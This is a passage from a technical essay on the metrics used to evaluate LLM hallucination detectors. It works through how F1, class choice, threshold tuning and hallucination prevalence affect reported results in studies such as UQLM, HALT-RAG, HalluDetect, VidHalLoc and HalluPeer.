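of all answers. With LLaMA2-13B, the detector has an accuracy of 0.843 and an F1 of 0.769 on RAGTruth, so E is 0.157 and the true positives are 26 percent of the answers. The positive class also includes any missed positives, which are at most the 15.7 percent of verdicts that were wrong. It must therefore make up between 26 and 42 percent of the data. Hallucinated answers are 34.9 percent of the full test set and correct ones 65.1 percent, so if Jia and colleagues used that set and computed F1 for a single class, the positive class is hallucinated answers. The detector's recall would then be about 0.75 and its precision about 0.79, with an F1 well above the all-positive baseline of 0.518.

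## UQLM, where thresholds are tuned on separate data and correct answers are the positive class

Unlike Jia and colleagues, Bouchard and Chauhan state which class their F1 measures, but only in a footnote. Their April 2025 paper introduces UQLM, a Python toolkit for detecting hallucinations, which they define as any content that is not factual. Their formal definitions label hallucinated answers 1, and the captions to their results refer to hallucination detection. For AUROC and F1, however, they labelled correct answers 1 and incorrect ones 0, according to the footnote. Their precision is therefore the share of unflagged answers that are correct, and their recall is the share of correct answers that the detector leaves unflagged.

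The arithmetic confirms the footnote's statement that correct answers are the positive class. On a question set where the model got 28 percent of answers right, a judge has a precision of 0.34 and a recall of 0.79. Out of every 1,000 answers, 720 are hallucinated. If those were the positive class, finding 79 percent of them at that precision would take about 1,670 flags, which is more than the total number of answers.

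The two models that answered the questions, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are long out of date, so the results don't show how well these detectors work on current models. The study is still a good example of what happens to F1 when researchers choose the threshold without using the test labels.

### The tuning protocol

Bouchard and Chauhan took 1,000 questions from each of six public datasets whose answers a program can grade. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, CSQA and AI2-ARC have multiple-choice questions on common sense and school science, and PopQA and NQ-Open ask for short factual answers. The model answered each question once, then 15 more times with some randomness. Six scores measure how much these answers agree. Two use token probabilities, which were available only for Gemini, and two come from the model itself and a different model acting as judges. An ensemble takes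 a weighted average of these scores.

Normalised semantic negentropy, the agreement score that did best most often, groups all 16 answers (the original and 15 repeats) by meaning. It gives a confidence of 1 if they form a single group, 0.75 if they form two groups of eight, and 0 if all 16 differ. Because the formula treats the original answer like any other, an original that disagrees with all 15 repeats still gets a confidence of 0.92 if the repeats agree with each other. Another score, non-contradiction probability, avoids this by comparing the original with each repeat.

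For each score, Bouchard and Chauhan searched a grid of thresholds for the highest F1 on four fifths of the answers. The published F1 is the average over the five held-out fifths. For the ensemble, they tuned the weights and the threshold together.

Tuning the threshold on separate data removes the upward bias that comes from choosing it with the test labels. It also makes the all-positive baseline a more reliable reference point, because random scores can no longer beat it on average.

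The results are still biased slightly upward, because Bouchard and Chauhan's main results table shows only the best member of each family of scores, chosen by its held-out F1. This bias is larger for the agreement scores, where the best is chosen from six, than for the judges, where it is chosen from two. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, acknowledge the same problem in their own comparison, where they choose the best single score by its AUROC on the test data.

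Under this protocol, F1 still depends on how common the positive class is and still gives precision and recall equal weight. The best held-out F1 on NQ-Open is 0.57, so for a calibrated score, the half-F1 rule would accept any answer with at least a 29 percent chance of being correct. This treats rejecting a correct answer as 2.5 times as bad as accepting a hallucinated one. A company that blocks doubtful answers to protect its customers probably considers accepting a hallucinated answer worse.

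### F1 on the six question sets

These are the F1 scores for Gemini's answers in the April 2025 text, which Bouchard and Chauhan had revised by November.

| Question set | Best agreement score | Best token-probability score | Best judge | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-ARC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| CSQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
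| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Gemini answered 28 percent of the NQ-Open questions and 70 percent of the SVAMP questions correctly. The all-positive baseline here accepts every answer, which gives an F1 of 0.44 on NQ-Open and 0.82 on SVAMP. The best agreement score beats the baseline by 0.13 on NQ-Open but by only 0.07 on SVAMP, although its F1 is far higher on SVAMP.

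The best judge's F1 is 0.04 above the baseline on NQ-Open and 0.22 below it on SVAMP. Its precision on SVAMP is 0.71, almost the same as the model's accuracy. It accepts about 52 percent of the correct answers and 50 percent of the wrong ones, so it barely distinguishes between them. Neither judge's AUROC on SVAMP exceeds 0.51, which is close to chance.

If tuning can choose a threshold that accepts every answer, even a useless score should get an F1 close to the baseline. The judge's F1 is low, so the search cannot have included such a threshold, which would have scored about 0.82 on the tuning data too. The judges return only 0, 0.5 or 1, and Bouchard and Chauhan define the ensemble's threshold as strictly between 0 and 1. If the same limits applied to single scores, every permitted threshold flagged every answer that a judge scored 0 (incorrect). A limited search range can therefore push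 F1 far below the baseline, even when the tuning and test data come from the same source.

The ensemble has the highest F1 outright only on GSM8K, and it ties for first on AI2-ARC and NQ-Open. In a version for NeurIPS 2025 that used four models, Bouchard and Chauhan found that the ensemble beat the best single score in 16 of 24 comparisons by F1 and 18 of 24 by AUROC.

On NQ-Open, the ensemble's average precision of 0.55 and average recall of 0.68 would give an F1 of 0.61, but the reported F1 is 0.57. This may not be an error, because the average of the F1 scores is lower than the F1 of the averages when precision and recall vary between folds. For example, two folds with precisions of 0.45 and 0.65 and recalls of 0.90 and 0.46 would produce the three reported figures. A gap this large suggests that the ensemble accepted quite different shares of the answers in different folds, which the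 average F1 alone does not show.

### Does 0.95 on AI2-ARC beat accepting everything?

Bouchard and Chauhan plot Gemini's accuracy on AI2-ARC but do not print the number. Precision and recall are enough to put a ceiling on it. For every 1,000 correct answers in the data, the ensemble accepts 990. Its precision is 0.91, so it must also accept

990 × 0.09 / 0.91 = 98

wrong answers. The data therefore contain at least 98 wrong answers for every 1,000 correct ones, which means an accuracy of at most about 0.91 and a baseline of at most about 0.95.

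If accuracy were at its ceiling, the ensemble's F1 of 0.95 would be no better than the baseline of accepting every answer. If accuracy were 0.85, the baseline would be 0.92 and the ensemble would beat it slightly. By the same calculation, the baseline on CSQA is at most 0.82, so the best F1 there, 0.81, could also be no better than accepting every answer. On PopQA the baseline is at most about 0.47, so the agreement score's F1 of 0.53 does beat it.

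The method can also compare detectors on AI2-ARC without knowing the accuracy:

| Score | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct answers rejected, per 1,000 correct | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 10 | 98 |
| Semantic negentropy | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 20 | 85 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 70 | 59 |
| Self-judge | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 200 | 60 |

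The minimum token probability accepts 39 fewer wrong answers than the ensemble but rejects 60 more correct ones. Despite its lower F1, it is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is more than about one and a half times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

### Swapping the classes

Where the accuracy is known, precision and recall for correct answers can be converted into the same measures for hallucinations. On NQ-Open, the best agreement score has a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.64. Out of 1,000 answers, 280 are correct, and the score accepts 0.64 × 280 = 179 of them. At a precision of 0.51 it accepts 351 answers in total. The other cells follow by subtraction:

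| | Hallucinated answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 548 | 101 |
| Accepted | 172 | 179 |

With hallucinations as the positive class, precision is 548/649 = 0.84, recall is 548/720 = 0.76 and F1 is 0.80. This F1 is much higher than the 0.57 obtained with correct answers as the positive class, although the detector's decisions are identical. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.84, so the detector is now 0.04 below its baseline instead of 0.13 above it.

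The same conversion for the other scores with a known accuracy gives:

| Question set | Score | F1, correct answers positive | Baseline | F1, hallucinations positive | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Best agreement score | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open | Best token-probability score | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open | Best judge | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| SVAMP | Best agreement score | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
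| SVAMP | Best token-probability score | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| SVAMP | Best judge | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The converted figures are approximate, because the published precision and recall are rounded averages over five folds. They also understate how well these scores could detect hallucinations, because Bouchard and Chauhan tuned the thresholds to identify correct answers. On NQ-Open, that tuning favours accepting answers that are more likely wrong than right. A threshold tuned to find hallucinations would flag most of those answers, and flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.84.

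Switching the positive class changes several comparisons. The agreement score has a higher F1 on SVAMP than on NQ-Open when correct answers are the positive class, but a lower one when hallucinations are. On NQ-Open, its F1 is slightly higher than the token-probability score's with one choice of positive class and lower with the other. Its F1 for hallucinations is below the baseline, even though it accepts 64 percent of the correct answers and only 24 percent of the hallucinated ones.

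### Filtered accuracy

Bouchard and Chauhan also report filtered accuracy, which a user can interpret more directly. It is the share of correct answers among those whose confidence exceeds a threshold, which is the same as precision for correct answers. They calculate it at ten preset thresholds from 0 to 0.9, without tuning for F1. At a threshold of 0, it equals the model's overall accuracy, so the graphs include a baseline.

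Filtering answers by the best agreement score at a threshold of 0.6 raised accuracy on NQ-Open from 0.28 to 0.63. At the same threshold, filtering by the best token-probability score raised accuracy on SVAMP from 0.70 to 0.85. Filtering by the judges' scores made almost no difference on four of the six sets, including these two. These accuracy changes are easier to understand than the judges' F1 scores of 0.48 on NQ-Open and 0.60 on SVAMP, which suggest that the judges were more useful on SVAMP.

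Filtered accuracy does not show how many answers remain after filtering. An increase from 0.28 to 0.63 would be of little use if only ten of 1,000 answers remained. On NQ-Open, at most 44 percent can have remained, because 28 percent of the original answers were correct and correct answers make up 63 percent of those left. Two scores may also keep very different numbers of answers at the same threshold, so a higher filtered accuracy can just mean a stricter filter. Comparing scores at the same share of answers kept avoids this problem.

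A company that used the agreement score on NQ-Open at the F1-tuned threshold would keep 35 percent of answers. Of those, 51 percent would be correct, compared with 28 percent of all answers. Most companies could tell from these percentages that the system was not ready for customers, but they could not tell this from an F1 of 0.57.

Bouchard and Chauhan suggest sending low-confidence answers to human reviewers, and argue that this is far more efficient than reviewing a random sample. The gain depends on how often the model answers correctly. From the counts above, 84 percent of the flagged NQ-Open answers are hallucinated, compared with 72 percent of a random sample. On SVAMP, about 76 percent of the answers flagged by the agreement score are hallucinated, compared with 30 percent of a random sample, so reviewers would find about two and a half times as many errors in the same number of answers.

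In their 2026 follow-up, Chauhan and colleagues used measures that do not require tuning a threshold. They tested newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on nine datasets and averaged the results over 25 random splits. One of their measures, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how fast the quality of the remaining answers improves as the least confident ones are removed. It is 0 for random removal and 1 for removing the worst answers first. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

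The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset, and its calibration error never exceeded 0.06. Good calibration lets a user choose a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error would be. Chauhan and colleagues call thresholds set without labelled examples brittle, because the same score can behave differently across models and subjects.

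They also trained ensembles on one dataset, such as a collection of mathematics problems, and tested them on another from the same field. The transferred ensemble still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases. These results do not show that a threshold would transfer, because a ranking can carry over to new questions when the threshold does not, as the XGBoost results on Gemma showed.

Another approach is to choose a threshold that meets a target error rate. *COIN* (2025) sets aside labelled answers, keeps those whose uncertainty is below a candidate threshold and counts the errors among them. It uses that count to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, then chooses a threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. The bound matters most when few answers remain. Even if none of 100 kept answers is wrong, the upper bound on the true error rate is about 3 percent at 95 percent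 confidence. The bound applies to new answers only if they resemble the labelled ones.

### HALT-RAG's precision floor

Researchers who want to keep F1 can instead rule out thresholds with too many false alarms. In *HALT-RAG*, where hallucinations are the positive class, Goswami and Kurra (2025) choose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a precision of at least 0.70.

Goswami and Kurra's detector compares a generated text with its source. It cuts both into windows of 320 tokens, and each pair of windows is scored by two language models trained to recognise contradiction and support. A simple classifier combines these scores with measures of length and word overlap, and a final step calibrates the result as a probability. They tested it on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated and correct summaries, answers to questions and dialogue replies.

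The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that half of the examples in each task are hallucinated, so the all-positive baseline has an F1 of 0.67. The false positive rates below also follow from those figures.

| Task | Threshold | Half of F1 | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.377 | 0.388 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.776 | 0.34 |
| Questions | 0.395 | 0.489 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.979 | 0.02 |
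| Dialogue | 0.421 | 0.370 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.739 | 0.32 |

Under the half-F1 rule, the first two columns should match if there is no precision floor. On summaries they differ by 0.011, which equals the detector's calibration error, so the floor probably had little effect. On dialogue the threshold is 0.05 higher than half of F1, and the precision of 0.706 is just above the floor. Both would be expected if the highest unrestricted F1 had a precision below 0.70 and the floor forced a stricter threshold.

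On questions, the threshold is well below half of F1. The floor can't be the reason, because it can only raise the threshold, and precision is far above 0.70 anyway. The gap is probably there because the detector separates the two classes so well that very few answers score between 0.395 and 0.489, so any threshold in that range would give almost the same F1.

The precision floor also prevents the detector from flagging everything, because half of the examples are hallucinated and flagging them all would give a precision of only 0.50. It would not prevent this on data where the share of hallucinations is at least as high as the floor. In the mixture-of-experts study, for example, flagging all of OLMoE's answers would satisfy a floor of 0.70 on every question set.

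A precision floor set on balanced data may not hold where hallucinations are rarer. If 10 percent of outputs were hallucinated and the detector's error rates stayed the same, its precision on summaries would fall from 0.71 to 0.22. It would fall to 0.21 on dialogue, but only to 0.87 on questions. To reach 0.70 on summaries at that prevalence, the detector would have to flag hallucinated summaries at 21 times the rate of correct ones, but at the published threshold it flags them at only 2.5 times the rate. A company would therefore need to set the floor on data with its own hallucination rate.

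Goswami and Kurra also separate tuning from testing less strictly than Bouchard and Chauhan do. Their classifier never scores an example it was trained on, but they fit the calibration, and appear to choose the threshold, on the same held-out predictions they use to report F1. This probably inflates F1 only slightly, because HaluEval has thousands of examples per task.

When the detector can withhold a verdict on the 10 percent or so of examples where it is least certain, precision on dialogue rises from 0.706 to 0.783, but F1 falls from 0.739 to 0.724 because recall on the remaining examples drops from 0.78 to about 0.67. On summaries, precision rises from 0.712 to 0.798 and F1 hardly changes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm missed hallucinations do and how much work it takes people to check the withheld examples, and F1 doesn't account for that work.

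## A legal chatbot, where detectors run at preset thresholds

Goswami and Kurra had thousands of labelled examples to tune on. A company that installs a ready-made detector often has none and leaves the threshold where the developer set it. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) compared two ready-made tools with its own detector on a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on complaints against businesses such as banks and airlines.

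The chatbot runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and answers from four passages that it retrieves from a collection of legal documents. Legal experts held 115 conversations with it, averaging 7.4 turns, and marked the hallucinations. Evaluators then judged whether each item a detector flagged was a real hallucination, and listed the hallucinations it missed. They assessed individual statements, so one conversation can contain several hallucinations.

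A statement counts as hallucinated if it conflicts with the retrieved documents or with facts the user gave. Phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses also count if they are missing from the documents, even if correct. "You must seek a lawyer" counts if the documents say no lawyer is needed, but "You may seek a lawyer" does not, because it is only a suggestion. The National Consumer Helpline's number never counts, because the chatbot has to give it in every reply.

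| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 0.279 | 0.984 | 0.435 | 2.6 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.306 | 0.969 | 0.465 | 2.3 |
| HalluDetect (Llama 3.1) | 0.546 | 0.806 | 0.651 | 0.8 |
| HalluDetect (GPT-4o mini) | 0.543 | 0.943 | 0.689 | 0.8 |

Precision and recall are averages over conversations, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two averages. Anaokar and colleagues call HalluDetect's recall statistically comparable to the other tools', but their tests give p-values of 0.0016 and 0.013, so HalluDetect probably misses more hallucinations.

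In the first version of the paper, Anaokar and colleagues tested LettuceDetect on only 40 of the conversations and reported an F1 of 0.406, below HHEM's. On all 115, its F1 rose to 0.465, above HHEM's. The two tools are therefore too close to rank with much confidence.

### Estimating the prevalence

The paper does not give the share of items that are hallucinated. As with Gemini's accuracy on AI2-ARC, though, precision and recall put a ceiling on it, because a detector can flag at most every item:

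π ≤ precision / recall

For HHEM this gives 0.279 / 0.984, or about 28 percent, so the all-positive baseline is at most about 0.44. Averaging over conversations raises these ceilings slightly, to 30 percent and 0.46. Compared with a baseline of 0.44, HHEM's F1 is 0.01 lower, LettuceDetect's is 0.02 higher, and the two versions of HalluDetect score 0.21 and 0.25 higher.

If the prevalence is well below the ceiling, all the tools beat the baseline by a wider margin. The prevalence depends on what counts as an item. Anaokar and colleagues report an average of 4.04 "detected hallucinations" per conversation. If these are HalluDetect's flags, its precision and recall imply about 2.3 real hallucinations per conversation, or almost one for every three turns. Some turns probably contain more than one, so the share of turns with a hallucination would be somewhat lower, which is consistent with the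 28 percent ceiling. If that share is close to the ceiling, HHEM flagged almost every turn.

Counting sentences would give a much lower baseline. A conversation has about 1,280 tokens, or perhaps 50 sentences. If 2.3 of those are hallucinated, the prevalence is about 5 percent and the baseline is 0.09. LettuceDetect's lead over the baseline could therefore be from about 0.02 to 0.38. The low end is more likely because both ready-made tools labelled the conversations turn by turn.

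The same precision and recall can come from a useless detector or a good one, depending on how common hallucinations are. If 28 percent of items were hallucinations, HHEM's results would mean it flagged practically everything. If 10 percent were, the same results would mean it caught 98 percent of hallucinations while flagging 28 percent of the other items, and its AUROC would be at least 0.71.

### Default settings

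Anaokar and colleagues do not state which thresholds they used for HHEM and LettuceDetect. They do not describe any tuning, so both tools probably ran at their default threshold of 0.5.

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trained a small model on RAGTruth to estimate the probability that each token of an answer is unsupported by the source. The tool joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a flagged passage. A single token above 0.5 is enough to produce a flag, and the chatbot's turns average more than 200 tokens.

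HHEM comes from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation services. HHEM compares a text with its source and returns a score from 0 for no support to 1 for full support. On its public leaderboard of language models, Vectara treats any text that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists 0.5 as the recommended threshold, which users can adjust for their application.

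In one example on Vectara's model card, the source says that the capital of France is Berlin, and the statement that it is Paris gets a support score of 0.01. The score is low because the tool checks whether the source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. In another example, "I am in United States" gets 0.65 when the source is "I am in California". That is above the default threshold, but a user who required 0.7 would flag it.

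HalluDetect also has a preset threshold. It retrieves twice as many passages as the chatbot did and prompts a language model to list suspicious statements. It then uses a second prompt to rate their severity from 1 to 5 and discards everything below 4. In one conversation, unsupported phone numbers for a consumer court got a 5, the court's location got a 4, and a closing offer of further help got a 1.

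The two ready-made tools behave very differently on the legal chatbot than on other data. On RAGTruth's 900 question-answering test responses, Vectara reports a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.54 for the open version of HHEM-2.1. These figures are consistent with the tool catching 87 of 160 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagging 43 of 740 correct ones. Kovács and Recski report a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.71 for the smaller LettuceDetect model on the same task. On the legal chatbot, both tools had a recall above 0.95 and a precision of about 0.3. If the thresholds were the same, the tools must have given the chatbot's replies much higher hallucination scores in general.

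A judge's yes-or-no verdict can shift just as far in the other direction. In Niu and colleagues' test, GPT-4-turbo caught nearly every hallucinated summary in RAGTruth but raised many false alarms. Vectara tested an earlier GPT-4 on RAGTruth's summaries and found a recall of 0.27 and a precision of 0.82. Vectara says in *HHEM 2.1* that it used the same prompt template and suggests that OpenAI's model updates caused the difference.

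Both ready-made tools now have newer versions. KR Labs, which develops LettuceDetect, reports an F1 of 0.818 on RAGTruth for its second generation, compared with 0.761 for the smaller first-generation model.

### Why the tools flagged so much

Anaokar and colleagues blame the chatbot's conversational style. Its replies are full of questions, suggestions and common-sense remarks, such as saying that a doctor should have given the correct medicines. These remarks are not in the legal documents, so a tool that checks replies against the documents flags them. In a conversation about an injury at a tattoo parlour, LettuceDetect flagged polite phrases and a question about whether the user had any evidence.

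This explanation is plausible, because Vectara and Kovács and Recski developed their tools mainly for summaries and direct answers. But some of the false alarms may come from a difference in definitions. Every reply includes the helpline number, which the evaluators never count as a hallucination. If the number is not in the retrieved passages, a tool can correctly flag it as unsupported, but the evaluators would count that flag as a false alarm.

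HalluDetect's prompts contain nearly the same exemptions as the evaluators' instructions, including the one for the helpline. Its developers had in effect adapted it to this chatbot, while the other tools probably ran unmodified. The comparison is useful to a company choosing between a custom detector and an unmodified one, but it does not show how well HHEM or LettuceDetect could perform with some adaptation.

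### A bad ranking or a bad threshold?

Precision and recall at one threshold cannot show whether a different threshold would help. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 items, 250 of them hallucinated, and gets about the same precision and recall as HHEM at its default threshold. The next two rows show possible results of tightening the detector's threshold to flag only 300 items.

| Threshold | Flagged | Hallucinations found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
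|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 880 | 246 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Stricter, with a good ranking | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Stricter, with a poor ranking | 300 | 84 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

A detector may rank statements well, scoring invented phone numbers as more suspicious than polite questions, but have a default threshold that is too loose. If it ranks them poorly, the two kinds of statement get similar scores and no threshold can separate them. The published results for HHEM and LettuceDetect are consistent with both cases, and distinguishing between the two would require the individual scores.

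The paper's explanation makes the poor ranking somewhat more likely. A question to the user has no support in a legal document, so it could easily score as low on support as an invented address. HalluDetect gets its higher precision from a second criterion, severity, rather than from a stricter test of support.

A best F1 would help settle this. If HHEM's were 0.82, the company could keep the tool and change the threshold. If it were 0.44, the company would need to use a different tool or remove the questions and stock phrases before scoring. Comparing HalluDetect with the other tools at their best thresholds would also be fairer.

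But a published best F1 of 0.82 would mislead a company with no labelled conversations. The company would get an F1 of 0.44 in either case, with more than two false alarms for every correct flag. Both numbers are useful, and the gap between them shows how much a user could gain from tuning the threshold.

A detector's fixed threshold can also affect later comparisons between chatbot versions. Anaokar and colleagues ran HalluDetect on simulated conversations with five versions of the chatbot. It flagged 0.82 hallucinations per turn in the basic version and 0.42 in the best one. Since nearly half of HalluDetect's flags were wrong in the human evaluation, some of this drop could be in false alarms rather than hallucinations.

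### VidHalLoc's frozen thresholds

*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (September 2026) takes an approach between using a default threshold and using the best one. Its benchmark, VidHalLoc, pairs a true answer about a video with a false one that changes a single detail. In one pair, people ride horses through shallow water in the true answer and lead the horses in the false one.

The researchers measure three kinds of accuracy. Factual accuracy is the share of true answers that the detector accepts, counterfactual accuracy is the share of false answers that it rejects, and overall accuracy is the share of pairs in which it does both. They chose each frozen threshold for its overall accuracy on the validation pairs, which come from different videos than the test pairs. They also report how often the true answer scores higher than the false one in the same pair, counting ties as half.

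PAC-S and EMScore measure the similarity between a text and a video. Owl-Con is a model trained to judge whether a video supports a sentence, and FIFA splits an answer into separate facts and checks each one.

| Detector | Factual | Counterfactual | Overall | True answer ranked higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-S | 48% | 57% | 7% | 60% | 0.53 |
| EMScore | 67% | 37% | 7% | 62% | 0.53 |
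| Owl-Con | 68% | 59% | 33% | 70% | 0.68 |
| FIFA | 44% | 89% | 35% | 75% | 0.66 |

PAC-S ranks the true answer higher in 60 percent of pairs but classifies both answers correctly in only 7 percent. It gets both right only when the threshold falls between their scores, which are usually very close because the answers differ in only one detail. Scores vary much more from one video to another. If the true and false answers score 0.81 and 0.80 for one video, and 0.70 and 0.69 for another, PAC-S ranks both pairs correctly. But at its threshold of about 0.756, it accepts both answers about the first video and rejects both about the second, so its overall accuracy is zero.

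In the test, PAC-S accepted both answers in 40.5 percent of pairs and rejected both in 49.6 percent. Its threshold fell between the two scores in only about 10 percent of pairs, and in almost three quarters of those it accepted the true answer.

A better threshold would not have helped much. Even with the threshold that did best on the validation pairs, overall accuracy on those pairs was only 13 percent for PAC-S and 10 percent for EMScore. Both fell to about 7 percent on the test pairs, partly because the best result on 100 pairs tends to be a lucky one. The ranking would still give some help to a user who could compare two versions of an answer, but most users have only one answer to check.

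Overall accuracy can also understate how informative a detector's scores are. Independent coin flips would get both answers right in 25 percent of pairs, far more than PAC-S or EMScore, but would also get both wrong in 25 percent. The two detectors get both wrong in less than 3 percent. Unlike coin flips, they give both answers in a pair nearly the same score.

F1 would rank these detectors differently. With false answers as the positive class, the accuracies imply an F1 of 0.54 for PAC-S, 0.44 for EMScore, 0.62 for Owl-Con and 0.73 for FIFA. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.67, which only FIFA beats. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 would raise PAC-S and EMScore to at least 0.67, possibly by flagging every answer, which would reduce their overall accuracy to zero.

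## Peer reviews, where hallucinations are rare

In VidHalLoc, half of the answers are false by design. Hallucinations can be far rarer in ordinary use, and then even a detector that misses none of them may have a very low F1. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for hallucinations in peer reviews, which are researchers' assessments of papers submitted to a conference. They count a statement as hallucinated if the reviewed paper contradicts or does not support it, even if a person wrote the statement. One reviewer wrote that a method had to minimise a quantity that the paper maximises. Another said the paper used the language model Phi-3, when it used Phi-2.

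Real hallucinations in peer reviews are hard to collect, so Lin and colleagues made artificial ones. They took 38,063 reviews of 12,000 papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and had a language model insert errors into individual sentences, choosing from 205 types. About half of the reviews in their synthetic test sets contain an inserted error, so flagging every review gives an F1 of 0.67. HHEM, one of the ready-made tools tested on the legal chatbot, scored only 0.53 on the NeurIPS reviews, even with a threshold tuned on training data. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 on the same reviews after fine-tuning (further training) on the synthetic ICLR reviews.

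### Twenty hallucinations in 1,161 reviews

Lin and colleagues then tried the fine-tuned detectors on 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews with no inserted errors. Two experts had found hallucinations in 20 of them, a prevalence of 1.7 percent. For comparison, the researchers prompted several models that had not been fine-tuned this way. Precision and F1 in the table are calculated from the published counts.

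| Detector | Flagged | Hallucinations found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 1,161 | 20 | 1,141 | 0.017 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 402 | 14 | 388 | 0.035 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 280 | 16 | 264 | 0.057 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 396 | 20 | 376 | 0.051 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 356 | 19 | 337 | 0.053 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
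| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 272 | 20 | 252 | 0.074 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 20 | 17 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B has a recall of 1 and a precision of 7.4 percent. It flagged 272 reviews, including all 20 with known hallucinations, and cleared the other 889, or 77 percent of the total. Its precision is more than four times the prevalence, which is the precision a weak detector would get if it reached a recall of 1 by flagging every review. A random selection of 272 reviews would include about five of the 20 on average.

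Lin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning did more than shift the model's threshold, because recall rose while the false positive rate fell from 29.5 to 22.1 percent. The rise in recall comes from detecting just one more review, but the 85 fewer false alarms are good evidence of a better detector. Some of the remaining false alarms may occur because reviewers sometimes repeat a paper's own exaggerated claims, which the detector mistakenly flags as the reviewer's hallucinations. Lin and colleagues noticed this problem in a separate inspection of flagged reviews.

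### What rarity does to precision

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B wrongly flags 22.1 percent of clean reviews. If 10 percent of reviews were hallucinated and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be

0.10 × 1 / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.221) = 0.33

The table gives the same calculation for both detectors at three prevalences.

| Prevalence | All-positive baseline | Qwen3-32B precision | Qwen3-32B F1 | Claude precision | Claude F1 |
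|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Claude's large lead in F1 almost disappears when half of the reviews are hallucinated. Qwen3-32B would have the higher F1 if more than about 55 percent were hallucinated.

Rarity also explains most of the fall in Qwen3-32B's F1 from 0.86 on synthetic reviews to 0.14 on authentic ones. Its precision and recall on the synthetic reviews imply a false positive rate of about 13 percent. With that rate, the same recall and the authentic reviews' prevalence of 1.7 percent, F1 would be 0.19. The rest of the fall comes from a higher false positive rate on authentic reviews.

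GPT-OSS-120B's results on the synthetic NeurIPS reviews imply that it wrongly flagged about 80 percent of the clean ones, but it flagged only 33 percent of the clean authentic reviews. This difference is harder to explain because people wrote both sets of clean reviews for the same conference. The prompts or the evidence given to the model may have differed between the tests.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent crime, describes the effect of rarity using the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For a flag to be right at least half the time, this ratio must be at least (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. For the authentic reviews, that minimum is 57. Qwen3-32B's ratio is 4.5 and Claude's is about 320, but Claude's rests on only three false alarms. The study estimates a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a tool American courts use to assess defendants,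 at a base rate of 17.3 percent. Those figures give a precision of 0.47, more than six times Qwen3-32B's, although the two ratios are nearly equal.

### When is the high-recall detector worth using?

Choosing between Qwen3-32B and Claude requires a judgement about costs. Suppose that missing a hallucination is c times as bad as checking a clean review for nothing. Measured in needless checks, Qwen3-32B's errors cost 252 and Claude's cost 3 + 3c. The two are equal when

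c = (252 − 3) / 3 = 83

Qwen3-32B is the better choice only if a miss is more than 83 times as bad as a needless check.

F1 fixes the trade-off between misses and false alarms, whatever the user's preference. Under the half-F1 rule, a miss counts as 2/F1 − 1 times as bad as a false alarm, which is only about 1.35 times at Claude's F1 of 0.85. A detector that found all 20 hallucinations would have a higher F1 than Claude only if it raised at most seven false alarms.

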